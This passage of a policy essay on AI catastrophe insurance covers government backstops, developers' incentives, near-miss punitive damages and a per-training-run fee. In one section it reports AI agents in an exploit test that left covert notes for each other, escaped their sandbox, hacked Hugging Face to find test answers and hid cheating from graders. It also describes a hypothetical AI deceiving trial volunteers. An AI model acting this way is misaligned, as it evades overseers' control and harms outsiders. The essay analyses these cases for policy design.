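If the insurer keeps its limit at $2 billion, the backstop cuts its expected payments by more than two-fifths. Suppose a programme of inspections would halve the chance of each of the three accidents for $8 million a year. Without the backstop, the inspections would save the insurer $12.1 million a year in expected payments, so it would pay for them. With the backstop, they would save it only $6.8 million, which is less than they cost, so it wouldn't.

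If the insurer instead uses the backstop to raise its limit to $20 billion, its expected payments come close to their old level, and the inspections are worth paying for again. Its expected payment for the $20 billion accident more than doubles, from $4 million to $8.8 million. But its maximum loss also rises, from $2 billion to $4.4 billion. An insurer unwilling to lose more than $2 billion could raise its limit only to $8 billion, and its expected payments would be $16.2 million.

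The point at which the government starts paying also matters. In the last row it starts at $2 billion, where private cover would have ended anyway, so the insurer still carries all the risk it carried before. CSIS recommends this arrangement in principle, with federal money paying for losses beyond what the industry's capital can cover rather than replacing that capital.

A $500 million threshold would displace very little private insurance today, since OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks is about $300 million. An insurer that raised its limit from $300 million to $20 billion with a backstop would have more than three times as much at stake. But if limits reach the billions by 2030, as Trout and colleagues hope, and the threshold is still $500 million, the government would be paying for accidents that insurers could cover alone. A law could raise the threshold as the private market grew,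 or offer federal reinsurance only to insurers that raised their limits.

None of this does much about the trillion-dollar accident, which even in the last row accounts for less than 2 percent of what the insurer expects to pay.

Even for terrorism, forecasters disagreed about what insurers would do without a backstop. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*, written just after TRIA lapsed at the end of 2014, expected most insurers to keep covering conventional attacks, because refusing might lose them a customer's other business. The potential loss from an attack was 8 to 12 percent of capital for most insurers, and they generally tried to keep it below 20 percent. Tom LaTourrette and Noreen Clancy of RAND, writing before the lapse, assumed that the share of large businesses with terrorism cover would fall from 63 percent to 21 percent. They took the size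 of the fall from older surveys and forecasts and called it quite uncertain.

Congress renewed the programme after 12 days, so nobody found out whether the free reinsurance had mostly replaced private money, as CBO's view implied, or had mostly supported cover that would not otherwise have existed, as LaTourrette and Clancy's view implied.

AI seems to fall somewhere between terrorism after 2001, which insurers stopped covering, and cyber risk, for which they kept selling insurance but less than businesses wanted. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) told the Treasury that a cyber programme would need a different design from TRIA, which Congress had created to restore coverage that insurers had excluded. FDD's *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation of the Cyber Insurance* (2025) describes the aim of a cyber programme as helping an immature market grow. An AI backstop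 would have to serve both aims to some extent, restoring excluded coverage and helping the market grow.

### What the developer stands to lose

A backstop can make the insurer more watchful but give the developer less reason to be careful. Suppose a developer with $250 billion causes the $20 billion accident. With a $2 billion policy and no backstop, the insurer pays $2 billion and the developer pays $18 billion. With a $20 billion policy and a backstop that covers 80% of the loss above $500 million, the insurer pays $4.4 billion, the government pays $15.6 billion and the developer pays nothing. The insurer loses more than twice as much as in the first case, but the two companies together lose $4.4 billion instead of $20 billion.

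The result is the opposite for a developer with only $1 billion. Without the backstop, the developer and its insurer would together lose $3 billion. With the backstop and the larger policy, the insurer alone would lose $4.4 billion. The two losses are equal when the developer has $2.4 billion. On these figures, a free backstop increases the pressure on poorly funded firms and reduces it on the rich firms that train most frontier models.

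The backstop weakens a rich developer's incentive to prevent accidents it could have paid for. It has much less effect on the incentive to prevent a trillion-dollar accident, which would still cost the developer everything it had. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by making the developer pay first, as Friedman's proposal for shared liability would, and having the government pay only what the developer and its insurer could not. A developer with $250 billion would then get no federal help with a $20 billion accident, because it could pay for the damage itself.

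### Comparing designs

Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and cuts the annual chance of the $20 billion accident from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. It prevents $20 million of expected harm a year, so society would be better off if the developer took it. The next table shows who would receive that $20 million benefit, in millions of dollars. Every arrangement with a backstop has a $20 billion policy limit.

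| Arrangement | Insurer saves | Developer saves directly | Others save |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop, $2 billion limit, developer with $250 billion | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| No backstop, $2 billion limit, developer with $1 billion | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| Government pays everything above $0.5 billion, free | 0.5 | 0 | 19.5 |
| Government pays 80 percent above $0.5 billion, free | 4.4 | 0 | 15.6 |
| The same, recovered later from five developers equally | 4.4 | 3.1 | 12.5 |
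| The same, with a risk-priced fee | 4.4 | 15.6 | 0 |

The developer benefits from the insurer's saving only if the insurer notices the precaution and lowers the premium. Even then, the precaution pays for itself only for the rich developer without a backstop and a developer that pays a fee based on its risk.

Free government cover for all losses above a threshold is the worst design for safety. If the threshold is $500 million, the insurer loses that amount whether the accident costs $1 billion or $20 billion, so it has no reason to care which happens.

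Making the insurer pay a percentage of the larger losses gives it a financial stake in preventing them, which Carpenter and colleagues, in AI Frontiers, call "skin in the game". In this example, a fifth isn't enough to make the precaution worthwhile for the insurer. If the insurer kept half of the loss above $500 million, the precaution would save it about $10.3 million, just enough to cover the cost. But the insurer would then be risking more than $10 billion on one client, and might refuse to sell the policy. When Congress considered raising insurers' share of terrorism losses above their deductibles from 15 to 20 percent, CBO expected the change to strengthen their incentive to charge riskier clients more, but only slightly.

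If the government later recovers its costs from the whole industry, the careless developer pays a fifth of them and its rivals pay the rest. If the government instead recovered them from every commercial policyholder in the country, as it would under TRIA, the developer would save almost nothing by being careful. An industry charge also gives rivals a reason to watch each other, but the nuclear industry's history suggests that a charge that comes only after a disaster may not be enough to make them do it. Trout points out that reactor owners had been liable for retrospective assessments since 1975, yet they formed an effective body to police themselves only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

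In theory, a risk-priced fee works best because it passes all of the government's savings on to the developer. In the example, the fee starts at $31.2 million a year and falls to $15.6 million when the developer takes the precaution. A flat fee of $31.2 million would raise the same amount at first but give the developer no reward for taking the precaution. The fee the government once charged reactor owners had the same problem.

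Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay the government a compulsory fee for each large training run, with the amount based on a survey of experts. He would leave out private insurers. The backstop then could not weaken insurers' scrutiny, but nobody with their own money at risk would be left to catch the government's mistakes.

The remaining design makes cover conditional on safety standards. CSIS suggests a precedent in the SAFETY Act of 2002, which protects makers of antiterrorism technology from some liability if their products pass government vetting. If the standards require the $10 million precaution, a developer that skips it could lose $15.6 billion of federal cover. If they don't require it, a developer has no more reason to take it than under free cover. Conditions therefore work best for precautions that experts already agree on, such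 as basic security for model weights, and do much less about dangers the standards don't yet address.

Stetler favours eligibility criteria that adapt over time and hopes they would make "brittle regulation" and licensing unnecessary. That seems unlikely, because somebody in government would have to write the criteria and decide which developers met them. If the law also required developers to have cover, a developer that didn't meet the criteria would have to stop work, much as if it had lost a licence.

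Enforcing the conditions after an accident would also be awkward, because if the government refused to pay when the developer had broken the rules, the victims would lose their compensation. The government could pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer, but only if the developer still had money. Checking compliance while the policy is in force would be better, though insurers might then rely on the government's certificate and stop doing their own inspections.

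### The guarantee that already exists

Supporters of a backstop say that developers wouldn't be fully exposed to the market even without one. In Trout's view, the state is already the insurer of last resort, because no government can credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse. Firms pay nothing for this protection and take less care because of it, which economists call "charity hazard". It helped to cause the 2008 financial crisis, when banks expected governments to treat them as too big to fail.

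Frontier AI may be approaching that position. Trout thinks American administrations of both parties increasingly regard it as critical to the economy and national security. Trout and colleagues note that the top AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch.

LaTourrette and Clancy tried to estimate the cost of an unwritten guarantee for terrorism losses. They found that ending TRIA would increase federal spending by $1.5 billion to $7 billion after an attack that did $14 billion to $26 billion of damage, because more victims would be uninsured and need disaster aid. For losses above about $50 billion, the government would spend less without the programme. The result depends on their assumption that two-thirds of the cover would disappear. If CBO was right that most insurers would stay in the market, TRIA would save taxpayers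 less.

Government aid to victims doesn't necessarily make a developer careless. If an accident bankrupts a developer, the developer loses everything whether or not the government helps the people it harmed. The incentive to be careful weakens if the aid reduces what victims can claim from the developer, or if the government rescues the developer itself.

Suppose the owners of a developer with $20 billion think there is a 50% chance that the government would save their whole investment after a catastrophe. They would act as though they had only $10 billion to lose. In the earlier worked example, such a firm cuts its spending on care from $69 million a year to nothing, which raises the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar accident from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100.

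The prospect of a rescue might not give a developer's shareholders less to fear, because a government could keep the developer's computers and staff working while wiping out the shareholders. The public might also demand punishment, and Trout accepts that a bailout becomes less likely if a disaster provokes a regulatory backlash. His brief look at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggested that the companies responsible received little charity, although they relied on the government's emergency services and funds.

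An explicit backstop lets the government ask for something in exchange. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, more openness and premiums that could pay for programmes to manage disruption from AI. The government could also share summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons or attack computer networks. No private evaluator could produce those scores, so an insurer that received them might examine a developer better than it could without the backstop.

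But writing a guarantee into law makes it certain. A developer that can only hope for a rescue still has some reason to fear an accident, and a free statutory promise would remove part of that fear. Developers could also still hope for a larger rescue. With a $20 billion policy limit, $980 billion of a trillion-dollar accident would fall outside the scheme, and the government would face the same pressure to help as before. So an explicit backstop improves on the unwritten one only if developers pay for it or accept conditions they would otherwise have avoided.

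### Whether the government would charge enough

Critics of backstops doubt that governments would negotiate tough terms. In the example, a free backstop above $500 million, with a $20 billion policy limit, would give each developer a subsidy worth $40.8 million a year, measured by the government's expected payments. Trout thinks insurers might charge 6 to 10 percent a year for such cover. At those rates, privately insuring the government's maximum payment of $15.6 billion would cost $940 million to $1.6 billion a year.

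A $40.8 million subsidy would hardly affect how much AI a company builds when it has raised more than $100 billion. The subsidy's effect on how careful the company is would be more worrying, for the reasons given above. The wide gap between the two prices is also a political problem, because developers could call the lower one fair, taxpayers could ask for the higher one, and there is no record of past claims to settle the argument.

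A free federal backstop can make firms less careful from the day it becomes law, even if it never pays out. An accident just below the threshold for payment would still hurt people. CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if private insurers turn out to cope well with AI, because it would never be used, but that is true only of federal spending.

Governments have a mixed record on charging for backstops. Congress has never charged insurers for terrorism reinsurance. R Street's *CBO confirms private insurers could take on way more terrorism risk* cites a CBO estimate that the government would have needed average premiums of nearly $600 million a year to cover its projected losses over a six-year extension. CBO noted in 2015 that Britain had recently raised the charge for its terrorism guarantee from 10 to 50 percent of the premiums the scheme collected. Such a large increase suggests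 either that the old price was far too low or that the price depended on more than risk. Australia's method is more promising because its scheme buys private reinsurance for part of what it covers, which gives the government some idea of the market price.

Charging after a disaster would be no easier. In *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget* (2020), CBO expects TRIA to save taxpayers money on average because of the surcharges, but warns that a later change of policy could stop the government from collecting them. Congress could plausibly spare AI developers from similar surcharges if they were in trouble and the stock market was falling.

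A fee might not drive many firms out of the market. *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2010) studied 1,808 large American corporations and found that price affected their demand for terrorism cover less than their demand for ordinary property insurance. AI developers may respond differently, since they would be insuring against lawsuits over harm to strangers rather than damage to their own buildings.

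Critics can also point to TRIA as a sign that temporary schemes tend to last. CBO observed that private reinsurers can't compete with free cover. Their absence then becomes a reason to renew the scheme.

Trout recommends that an AI programme have an expiry date, rules that shift more of the risk to private firms over time, as the nuclear scheme's did, or both. An expiry date alone seems weak, given TRIA's record. A threshold that rises automatically would require less of politicians, because it would keep rising unless they acted to stop it.

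### What happened with banks, floods and terrorism

The best evidence on pricing guarantees comes from deposit insurance. In the United States, the FDIC, a federal agency, promises to repay depositors if their bank fails. Depositors then have less reason to check whether the bank is lending recklessly, just as an insurer with a generous backstop has less reason to examine an AI developer. Grossman (1992) found that American savings institutions that gained deposit insurance early in the twentieth century then took more risk than uninsured ones. Ioannidou and Penas (2010) found that introducing deposit insurance in Bolivia made banks more likely to issue subprime loans.

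For nearly 60 years the FDIC charged every bank the same premium rate, regardless of risk. After the banking crises of the 1980s and early 1990s, Congress made it introduce risk-based premiums in 1993, according to a Compliance Alliance notice of the agency's own history. *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* (Shoukry, 2023) tested whether such premiums work, using a change that reached some American banks earlier than others, so that some had more to gain from being safe than similar banks did. Shoukry found that these stronger price incentives curbed moral hazard, but that the differences in premiums also led to distortions, including regulatory arbitrage, in which firms exploit differences between rules.

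This is the strongest evidence that a government can use a fee to make firms safer. But the fee was less impressive politically. According to *Should Bank Liability Structure Influence Deposit Insurance Pricing?* (2002), an FDIC working paper, most banks paid nothing whenever the insurance fund exceeded 1.25 percent of insured deposits. Most banks therefore paid no fee in good times, when they may be most tempted to take risks.

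Deposit insurance doesn't always make banks reckless, either. Axios' *Deposit insurance isn’t the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) describes research covering 1994 to 2015, which found that banks that relied more on insured deposits generally took less risk than others, or no more. One explanation is that a bank with a stable supply of deposits is under less pressure to chase profits. Another is that regulators watch insured banks closely. Since most banks paid no premium for part of that period, supervision may explain more of the result than premiums do.

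Neither explanation transfers easily to AI. A backstop wouldn't free a developer from competing with its rivals, and no US agency examines frontier developers the way bank examiners examine banks. The FDIC could also base premiums on capital and other measures of a bank's health, and it had many past bank failures to learn from.

Federal flood insurance shows the danger of underpricing government cover. The government has sold it to homeowners since 1968, often for less than the risk justified, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion that the programme owed the Treasury. Brookings (2016) argues that public catastrophe cover of this kind drives out private insurers over time and leads owners to take fewer precautions and to settle in dangerous places. Higher losses then lead to more demands for federal help.

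The evidence that flood cover makes individual owners careless is weaker than this suggests. Trout thinks the programme's poor pricing would probably have made them careless if not for quirks of human psychology, and he cites research suggesting that people who insure against disasters may also do more to prevent damage. The programme also encourages towns to reduce flood losses, and National Affairs' *Insuring against Catastrophic Risk* says they would do less without it. Homeowners who buy cover because they are worried may well be careful too, but the same need not be true of an AI developer that buys it because the law requires it.

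The most direct evidence about insurers themselves comes from terrorism insurance. *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011) compared how widely American insurers spread their risks in ordinary property insurance, which had no federal backing, and in terrorism insurance, which had free federal reinsurance. Insurers were much less diversified in terrorism insurance. The study calls this "tentative evidence for moral hazard". The caution seems right, because likely targets cluster in a few cities, so terrorism policies might be more concentrated than property policies even without a backstop. The study also measured how insurers chose their risks, not how closely they inspected their clients.

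An insurer with a free backstop might cover thousands of businesses that all depend on the same AI model, because the government would pay for most of the losses if that model failed. The government could discourage this by asking each insurer how much of its cover depended on each model, and by paying a smaller share of the losses where too much depended on one.

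## Charging developers for losses nobody could pay

A government can borrow to compensate victims after a disaster has bankrupted every insurer, but only if the government still exists. After a $1 trillion accident, victims could at least divide up what the developer owned, and the prospect of losing it gives the developer some reason to be careful. After human extinction there would be no claimant, court, insurer or treasury, so, as Trout notes, governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too. A law that makes developers pay afterwards does not deter them from risking extinction, because everyone knows in advance that nobody would be left to enforce it.

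In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil puts extinction in a broader class of "practically non-compensable" harms. The class also includes disasters that leave survivors but no working courts, and those that cost more than anyone could collect. Weil and Trout both want developers to face the cost of these harms before they happen.

### Why fear of dying is not enough

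Extinction would kill developers too, so one objection is that they need no legal threat. Weil accepts that this gives them some reason to be careful, but suggests it may not be enough, using the example of a project with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world.

American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million. At that rate the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80 billion, more than the $50 billion the developer can expect to make. The founder's own life accounts for only $10 of that loss. Even a founder who valued their own life a thousand times as highly would count only $10,000 against the project. These figures exclude the people who would have lived later.

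Self-preservation matters much more when the risk is high. A founder who believed a project had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would have a strong selfish reason to stop. But some leading researchers doubt that the danger exists. Weil cites Yann LeCun, then at Meta. Others may believe in the danger but expect a rival to build the same system anyway, in which case stopping would not make them much safer.

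### Whether ordinary precautions also prevent catastrophes

Ordinary insurance may already reduce the risk of catastrophe somewhat, if Weil is right that precautions against insurable losses also help prevent catastrophes. His example, the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, is a useful test of the argument.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the public internet. The models worked as agents and could reach Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages.

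In May, agents in earlier training runs had started leaving each other notes in Artifactory. By May 26, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Responders traced a June 27 monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted that decision. On July 5, after Artifactory crashed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

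The next day, agents found a new way to pass messages, and on July 9 one of them used another unknown flaw to get onto the internet. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login credentials they found exposed online to break into its production servers and copy four private code repositories.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Many of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and those accounted for 93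 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

The breach is good evidence for Weil's argument where loss of control is concerned. A hacked company's repair bill is an ordinary insurable loss, and an insurer that expected to pay it would have wanted OpenAI to stop the test on June 27. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. An insurer could require safeguards like these without knowing anything about the risk of extinction.

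But an insurer that checked on OpenAI once a year would have missed the whole sequence, which took about two months. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards because a test with them on would have understated what the models could do. An insurer worried about hacking claims might press a developer to run fewer dangerous tests, and the developer would then know less about the worst things its models could do.

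For several other risks the overlap is small or absent:

- **Engineered viruses.** A model can give a terrorist useful biological advice through an ordinary customer account, without escaping from anything.
- **Released weights.** Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer contain or monitor the copies.
- **Racing.** In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI rushes to stay ahead and causes an accident. No court would hold Meta liable, so Meta's insurer would have no reason to object.
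- **Patient deception.** A system that behaved well until it could do serious harm would cause no small claims for an insurer to learn from.

If developers train models only to stop causing visible trouble, they may remove the warning signs without removing the danger. There is already a hint of this problem in OpenAI's finding that its models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the software that graded them. However, the attempts OpenAI saw did not change the records that its graders and monitors relied on.

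### Damages for catastrophes that nearly happened

Weil's better-known proposal is for courts to charge developers for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a far worse one, the court would award punitive damages on top of compensation.

Weil's example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some fall ill. This shows that the system will pursue a goal in ways its owners never intended, and they could not have been sure beforehand that it would do so only on such a small scale.

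Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a formula for each victim's punitive award, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. *C*ₚ is the victim's compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm for which victims could collect, so the first fraction is the victim's share. *E*ₚ measures how closely this kind of injury is tied to the catastrophe. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. *E*ₐ is the average of *E*ₚ across all the harms for which victims could collect.

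In the earlier three-loss example, a rich developer could pay for the $1 billion and $20 billion accidents, which together account for $60 million of expected harm a year. The $1 trillion accident, which it could not pay for, accounts for another $100 million. If both smaller accidents are equally tied to the largest one, punitive damages for each would be 100/60, or about 1.67, times compensation. The developer would owe an extra $1.67 billion after the first accident and $33.3 billion after the second. Its expected punitive damages would be $100 million a year, which equals the expected harm it would otherwise have ignored.

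If the developer halved the chance of the $1 trillion accident, *N* and the developer's expected punitive damages would both fall to $50 million. If it instead halved only the chance of the smaller accidents, *C*ₜ would fall to $30 million, the multiple would double, and its expected punitive damages would stay the same. This partly addresses Weil's main worry, that developers might get rid of small accidents and leave the large risk alone, but a developer that eliminated every small accident would still never pay anything.

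How much a developer should expect to pay depends heavily on how courts measure *C*ₜ. Weil defines it as expected harm but suggests that courts could instead estimate the harm a system has actually done. In the three-loss example, using actual harm would limit punitive damages to $100 million after either of the smaller accidents. Since one of them happens in only about 2.2 percent of years, the developer would expect to pay about $2.2 million a year instead of $100 million.

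Weil's figures for the clinical trial use the shortcut. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the court finds a 0.2 percent chance that the system would have caused a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages. This total charges the developer the right amount only if the smaller harm was certain. If the smaller harm had a 10 percent chance, the total would have to be $20 billion.

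### Whether courts could award them

American courts normally allow punitive damages only when a defendant acted with malice or recklessness. They have kept this rule despite decades of criticism from economists, and Weil thinks they are unlikely to drop it, but state legislatures could change it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, adds that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on a risk that never materialised.

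The constitutional limits on punitive damages are harder to change. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. The court said that few awards of ten or more times compensation would be constitutional, and that when compensation is already substantial, an equal amount in punitive damages may be the most a court can add. The multiple of 1.67 in the three-loss example might survive, though a judge could well cut it to 1 when compensation runs into billions. The multiple of 200 in Weil's clinical trial appears to have no chance of surviving.

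An earlier decision, *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), was more permissive. It upheld $10 million in punitive damages on only $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the potential loss ran to millions of dollars. That seems to support charging for harm that might have happened, but TXO had knowingly brought a baseless claim to another company's oil and gas rights, and the potential loss would have fallen on its opponents in the same lawsuit. An AI catastrophe would fall mostly on strangers, and *State Farm* forbids courts to use punitive damages to decide other people's "hypothetical claims". A statute would at least give developers fair warning, which Weil thinks would meet part of the constitutional concern.

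Courts can also award punitive damages only if someone sues. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave the company special access to its models for defensive work, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. If a victim prefers a partnership to a lawsuit, the court has no damages to multiply. Large punitive damages would also give developers a strong reason to keep quiet about near misses.

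### Whether insurers could cover them

American laws that forbid insurance against punitive damages rest on the theory that a wrongdoer should feel the punishment. These laws could do harm when the punitive damages are for near misses. A developer with $20 billion would spend all of it on compensation after the $20 billion accident, so the threat of another $33.3 billion in punitive damages would give it no extra reason to be careful. And an insurer that didn't cover punitive damages would have no more reason than before to study the largest risk.

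If insurers could cover punitive awards, they would expect to pay for part of the catastrophe. In the three-loss example, with a $20 billion policy limit, halving the risk of the $1 trillion accident would save the insurer about $17.7 million a year instead of $1 million, mostly because punitive awards after the $1 billion accident would be smaller. The insurer would then save money by funding the $5 million testing programme it would otherwise refuse. With a $2 billion limit, it would save only about $3.4 million, too little to justify the programme.

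Weil would set the boundary between the two kinds of damages according to how much insurance a developer can buy. In the AXRP interview, he puts the largest policies then available at around $10 billion. Courts would treat risks above that amount as uncollectable unless the developer proved it could buy more coverage. For a developer with a $100 billion policy, the boundary would be $100 billion.

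Trout makes four objections to the whole scheme. It would extend punitive damages further than courts ever have. The smaller harms that accompany the worst risks may be hard to find. Courts would estimate those risks inconsistently and without all the available information. Finally, the signal to developers would be so indirect and noisy that they might prefer to spend their money on lawyers.

Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to the amount they expect to pay. That is true if a developer can pay every award, but one that high awards would bankrupt will expect to pay too little overall. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested setting punitive damages by a formula based on a checklist of danger signs, which would leave juries less discretion. Weil objects that many of the signs are matters of degree and that the formula is fairly arbitrary.

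Weil's better argument is that a jury would know more than a regulator, because it would decide after seeing how a system had failed. He admits this doesn't help if the failure that matters most comes without warning.

### A fee for each training run

Trout proposes charging developers before any accident happens. They would have to join a government programme, which he calls the AI Disaster Insurance Program, before training any model above a set size. The government would indemnify them in return for a fee on each run. Trout would measure size by "effective compute", the number of calculations in the run multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are.

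A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts would estimate how likely it was in a yearly survey. In the three-loss example, the fair fee for a 0.01 percent chance of a $1 trillion accident would be $100 million a year. If the developer trained four models of equal risk, it would pay $25 million for each. Halving the risk would save it $50 million a year, ten times the cost of the $5 million testing programme.

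The developer gets that saving only if the fee depends on how it behaves. Trout criticises the government's old nuclear fee because it didn't depend on behaviour. But his sample survey question, about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute, has much the same flaw. If the fee were based on the answers, a developer could lower it only by training a smaller model. To tie the fee to behaviour, the experts would have to judge each developer separately, and most experts would have little inside knowledge.

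Extinction is especially hard to price. If it is valued as a loss of $80 quadrillion, the fee for a training run with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it would be $80 million. At one in a million the fee would be $80 billion, and at one in 10,000 it would be $8 trillion, which no developer could pay. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by at least this much, so the same run might be cheap or effectively illegal depending on which estimate the government used.

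### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Developers have a reason to play down the risk in a survey about fees. To counter this, Trout would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check. Respondents answer the question and predict how everyone else will answer. They are rewarded for giving answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

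Someone who gives answer *k* receives this score:

ln(*x̄*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + *α* Σⱼ *x̄*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x̄*ⱼ)

Here *x̄* is the share of respondents who gave an answer, *ȳ* is the geometric average of the predictions of that share, and *y* is the respondent's own prediction. The first term rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. The second term, summed over all possible answers *j*, penalises bad predictions, and *α* sets the weight of that penalty.

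Suppose the survey asks 100 experts whether a planned training run has a "high" or "low" risk of disaster. Everyone predicts that 20 percent will say "high", but 30 percent do. The first part of the score is ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41, for those who said "high", and ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13, for those who said "low". Those who said "high" do better because their answer was more common than anyone expected. Everyone made the same prediction, so everyone loses the same small amount on the second part.

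This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who privately considers the risk high will usually expect "high" answers to be more common than the average respondent predicts. If enough respondents are honest, honesty is the best strategy for each of them.

Collusion defeats this scoring method. If 15 of the 30 experts who believe the risk is high agree to say "low", only 15 percent of all the experts say "high". The score for "high" falls to ln(0.15/0.20), or −0.29, and the score for "low" is +0.06. Honest experts then lose money, while the liars gain money on top of whatever they save in fees.

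Trout would fine colluders heavily, reward whistleblowers and make sure that most respondents were independent experts. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee. Trout points out that each developer would then gain by breaking a pact, because its answers could raise its rivals' fees. But this would also give it a reason to exaggerate how dangerous its rivals are.

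The deeper problem is that the method never checks answers against what happens. It can draw out what experts honestly believe, but it won't reveal a mistake they all share. Honest opinion may be the best source available for a catastrophe with no precedent, but a fee based on it could be wrong by a factor of a hundred for years. Trout says the studies so far agree with the theory and that the method needs more testing.

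### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would use the fees to help fund the safety research that developers tend to neglect. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money through a scheme called quadratic financing. The standard formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the roots and squares the total.

If five developers each give $1 million to a project, it receives $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million alone, the project receives $5 million and the government adds nothing. The scheme therefore favours research that many developers expect to use. A developer could cheat by giving its $5 million through five front organisations, so the government would have to check who the contributors were.

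Money spent on research isn't available to compensate victims. This makes no difference for extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate, and it matters little for a $1 trillion accident, because the fees would be tiny compared with the damage. In the example, five developers each paying $100 million a year would raise $500 million a year and take 2,000 years to reach $1 trillion.

### Taxes, insurance and limits on development

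Only part of this is insurance. Near-miss damages are a liability that insurers could partly cover. Trout's fee would buy protection against a disaster that a government could survive, but nobody could take on the loss from extinction, so for that risk the fee is simply a tax. Trout accepts this description and says the programme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others.

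Weil supports such taxes for carbon dioxide, because every tonne does the same damage and is easy to count. But two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks. Weil wants to tax dangerous behaviour rather than AI in general, but doubts that anybody can measure the danger before release. Weil adds that a regulator able to measure it perfectly could just decide whether to allow the release.

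| Approach | When the developer pays | Who estimates the largest risk | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions required by ordinary insurers | Every year, through premiums | Nobody | Dangers that cause no small claims |
| Near-miss damages | After a smaller accident | A jury | No warning, no lawsuit, or a bankrupt developer |
| Risk-priced fee | Before each training run | Surveyed experts | Shared mistakes, or collusion |
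| Limit on development | It gives up the profits of forbidden work | Lawmakers or a regulator | A badly placed limit, or foreign rivals that ignore it |

A direct limit, such as a ban on training models above a certain capability, doesn't require the government to put a price on extinction, but someone still has to judge the risk to decide where the limit goes. Weil expects politicians to set the limit badly and thinks a worldwide ban would be extraordinarily hard to enforce. He also concedes that only a ban could stop a developer from releasing a system that everyone had good reason to think was safe but that would kill everybody.

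*Addressing Catastrophic Risks* takes the more usual economic view that societies often should not try to eliminate catastrophes. It gives a ban on deepwater drilling as an example of a remedy that would often be undesirable, and prefers liability, regulation and taxes that reduce risks to an efficient level. That is reasonable for oil spills, because a country that sets its drilling tax too low can count the damage after a spill and raise the tax. After human extinction, nobody would be left to raise a fee that had been too low. A limit on development that turned out to be too strict could do great harm, including years without useful medicines and other products, but people could still relax it. That is a strong reason to prefer limits for the few kinds of work that might plausibly end in extinction, and to use fees and damages where people would survive a mistake in the price.
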